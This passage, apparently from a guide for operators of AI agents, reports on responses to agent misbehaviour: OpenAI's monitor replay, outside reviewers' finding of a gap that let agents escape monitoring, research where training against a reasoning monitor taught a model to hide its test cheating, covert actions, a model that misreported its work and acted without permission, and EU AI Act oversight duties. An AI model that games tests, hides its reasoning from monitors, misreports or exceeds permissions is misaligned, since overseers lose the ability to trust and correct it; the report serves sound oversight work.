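To decide whether to restore access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be low severity. One was an unnecessary attempt to connect to other employees' computers. The company then restored limited access. Several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention. It had deliberately made the monitor cautious at first and was now adjusting it to reduce needless interruptions.

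Other operators may find it useful to follow the same order: pause, learn from the failures, add a safeguard, test it on those failures, and reopen in a limited way. The evidence that the safeguards worked is limited. OpenAI gives no counts, and it rated the severity of the misses itself. The replay covered places where the model had already failed, so it could not show how the monitor would handle a new kind of failure. OpenAI also cautions that the model does not always attempt the same action twice, so some of the improvement could be due to chance.

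Two outside researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later reviewed OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had since fixed the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes. The flaws may not have affected the new monitor for long runs. Still, before restoring access because a monitor has raised no alarms, an operator should confirm that the monitor receives every action.

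### When retraining is the wrong first step

OpenAI retrained its model only after studying what had gone wrong, and made other changes alongside the retraining. Retraining first would change the agent that the shop is trying to investigate, and could alter behaviour unrelated to the alarm. If the shop trains the agent on its seeded cases, a good score on those cases afterwards may mean only that the agent has learned them, so the shop should keep a separate set that it never uses in training.

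Even a large improvement can be hard to interpret. In an experiment with Apollo Research, described in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about written rules against deception before acting. Covert actions, in which the model deliberately withheld or distorted relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. Rare serious failures remained, and OpenAI warns that the models may have become better at recognising tests, which would make the improvement look larger than it was.

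Sometimes it is better to abandon a version than to correct it. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview that thezvi quotes, that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and pushed ahead on tasks without asking the user's permission. The company kept GPT-6 Astra in service and hoped to train later models from the same base. The invented shop can likewise return to the agent's earlier version while it looks for the cause, provided that version still works with the current tools.

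If the shop does retrain the agent, rewarding it for every escalation would raise the rate, but mostly by adding needless questions. Suppose a review costs $10, an error costs $100 and the agent gets a bonus of $8 per escalation. A review then effectively costs the agent $2, so it escalates whenever its chance of being right is below 0.98, instead of 0.90. If it has a 95% chance of being right on 3,000 of the requests it used to settle alone, it now sends all of them to staff. Those reviews cost the shop $30,000 and prevent $15,000 worth of errors, and the escalation rate rises from 12% to 42%. With a bonus above $10, the agent would escalate everything.

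This follows from the cost rule and is not a measured result, but Jarmak describes the same problem for measures in general: a system scored only on recall does best by returning everything. Staff with 4,200 cases to read would probably also read each one less carefully. The reward should therefore depend on whether the agent was right to escalate or to act, using human-labelled cases, so that a needless question and a missed handoff both lower the score.

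### Training against a monitor

Another tempting repair is to train the agent with a monitor that reads its reasoning and penalises thoughts such as "asking would delay the refund". Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this kind of training in March 2025.

In one study, a reasoning model from the same family as o3-mini learned to solve programming tasks. It earned its reward by passing automatic tests, and it found ways to pass them without doing the work. A weaker model, GPT-4o, monitored it for cheating. The monitor caught 60% of the cheating in two widespread forms when it saw only the model's actions, and 95% when it could also read the model's reasoning, because the model often wrote that it intended to cheat.

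The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, starting before cheating had become common in training. At first, the model solved more tasks honestly. With further training, it still cheated at a substantial rate but stopped mentioning this in its reasoning, so the monitor, which read that reasoning, missed almost all of the cheating. Baker and colleagues recommended that developers not apply strong training pressure to the reasoning, even though this means accepting some models that openly write about misbehaving.

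The experiment used programming tests and one family of models, so it does not show how quickly a refund agent would learn to hide its reasons for not asking. But the agent in OpenAI's July case openly described its purpose when it disguised the credential, and this training can remove that kind of openness.

OpenAI's later *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* found that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs, but warned that this may not hold if training changes. Another study, described in The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, tested whether more than 13 models could follow instructions about their reasoning. Most complied less than 10% of the time, though they followed similar instructions for their final answers much more often. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers made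 them even less able to control their reasoning.

That is less reassuring now that GPT-6 Astra has reached 60.9% compliance, in September 2026. The tests used reasoning of different lengths, so the exact figures are not comparable. They also measured whether models can shape their reasoning when told to, whereas Baker and colleagues showed that a model can learn to do so when its reward depends on it.

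Developers have since exposed reasoning to graders by accident. OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that some training runs for several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, gave graders access to the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning). OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agreed with the analysis. Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8% of the chains of thought to the reward function for Claude Mythos and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

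These accidents are weaker tests than Baker and colleagues' experiment, because the graders were not set up to punish bad thoughts. But they show that a policy against grading the reasoning needs its own monitoring, since OpenAI discovered its errors only after building an automatic system to look for them.

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning under which automated graders do not see the model's step-by-step reasoning. According to the Indian Express, the guidelines apply only to this stage of training and not to deployed models. Operators can follow the same principle by using the monitor to find cases for people to investigate and keeping its verdicts out of the agent's reward. They may also need to be careful about how they choose between versions of the agent. If the invented shop tries five sets of instructions and keeps the one whose reasoning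 triggers the fewest alerts, it may keep the version whose reasoning explains the least about its actions.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some of these responses for high-risk systems. These include systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit assessment, education and critical infrastructure, and AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and lifts. A refund agent would probably belong to neither group, but an agent that screens job applicants would belong to the first.

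| Article | Who it binds | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | Providers, who develop the system or sell it under their name | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice anomalies, avoid relying on it too readily, override its output and stop it |
| 26 | Deployers, who use it in their work | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority; monitor the system; keep its logs for at least six months; if it may present a risk, suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities |
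| 72 | Providers | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, following a written plan |

Of the three articles, Article 26 comes closest to prescribing what to do after an alarm. None of them mentions an escalation rate or sets a level at which it becomes a concern, so operators have to choose their own triggers. Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. If the invented shop deleted records after six months, it would lose the first month's evidence for the baseline soon after noticing a five-month decline.

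The duties do not apply yet because an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, regardless of when technical standards are ready. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) confirms that the new dates apply to both providers and deployers.

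Article 72 is in a different chapter from the postponed sections, but in practice its duties should begin on the same dates, because it concerns only high-risk systems and the rules that define those systems are among the postponed ones. The amendment also means that providers no longer have to follow a European Commission template for the written plan, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

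Systems in use before the relevant date are generally exempt from the Act until their design changes significantly. An operator that later retrains or redesigns such an agent will need to check whether the change ends the exemption.

### Should the law require approvals?

Anthropic argues that it is too early for rules that prescribe how people and agents interact. It says that requiring approval for every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, since experienced users move away from approvals. It wants regulators to ask whether people can effectively monitor an agent and step in. In the company's test of permission prompts, most testers approved a plainly dangerous command, which supports the claim that requiring approvals may not make people safer.

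Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run with fewer interruptions, and its evidence comes mainly from programming. The company acknowledges that programming is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and compare the results before release. It expects the shift away from approvals to be slower or to take another form where checking an agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it. A customer's refund is also harder to reverse than a change to unreleased code.

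Competition is part of the case for binding requirements. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, and has since cited the cost of that pause as a reason for common standards. Without such standards, a company that stops to investigate can fall behind competitors that keep going. OpenAI wants the first threshold to focus on whether developers can reliably monitor their models. But its proposal concerns the most advanced models rather than ordinary deployments. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

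A second argument is that companies should not be the only judges of their own oversight. METR and Redwood found flaws that OpenAI had not fixed, but they had access because OpenAI agreed to it, and OpenAI could redact sensitive material from the public summary. A legal duty could give reviewers access without the company's consent. Law already has some influence. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company ties to Californian and EU rules, in some cases covers models used only inside the company, where the risk is that they circumvent oversight.

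The two sides are closer than they appear. Article 14 of the EU AI Act mostly requires that people can understand, override and stop a system, which Anthropic also asks for. It requires separate confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, with some exceptions. A law could also require human approval for a short list of serious actions rather than for every step. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled were irreversible, so a rule limited to those would interrupt agents about once every 125 calls.

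Even a short list of reserved decisions would not ensure that people read what they approve. Current evidence therefore better supports requiring operators to keep independent records, audit unescalated cases and suspend an agent that skips a reserved decision than requiring human approval of every action. Operators could also reduce needless questions, as long as they could show that the required ones still reached a person.
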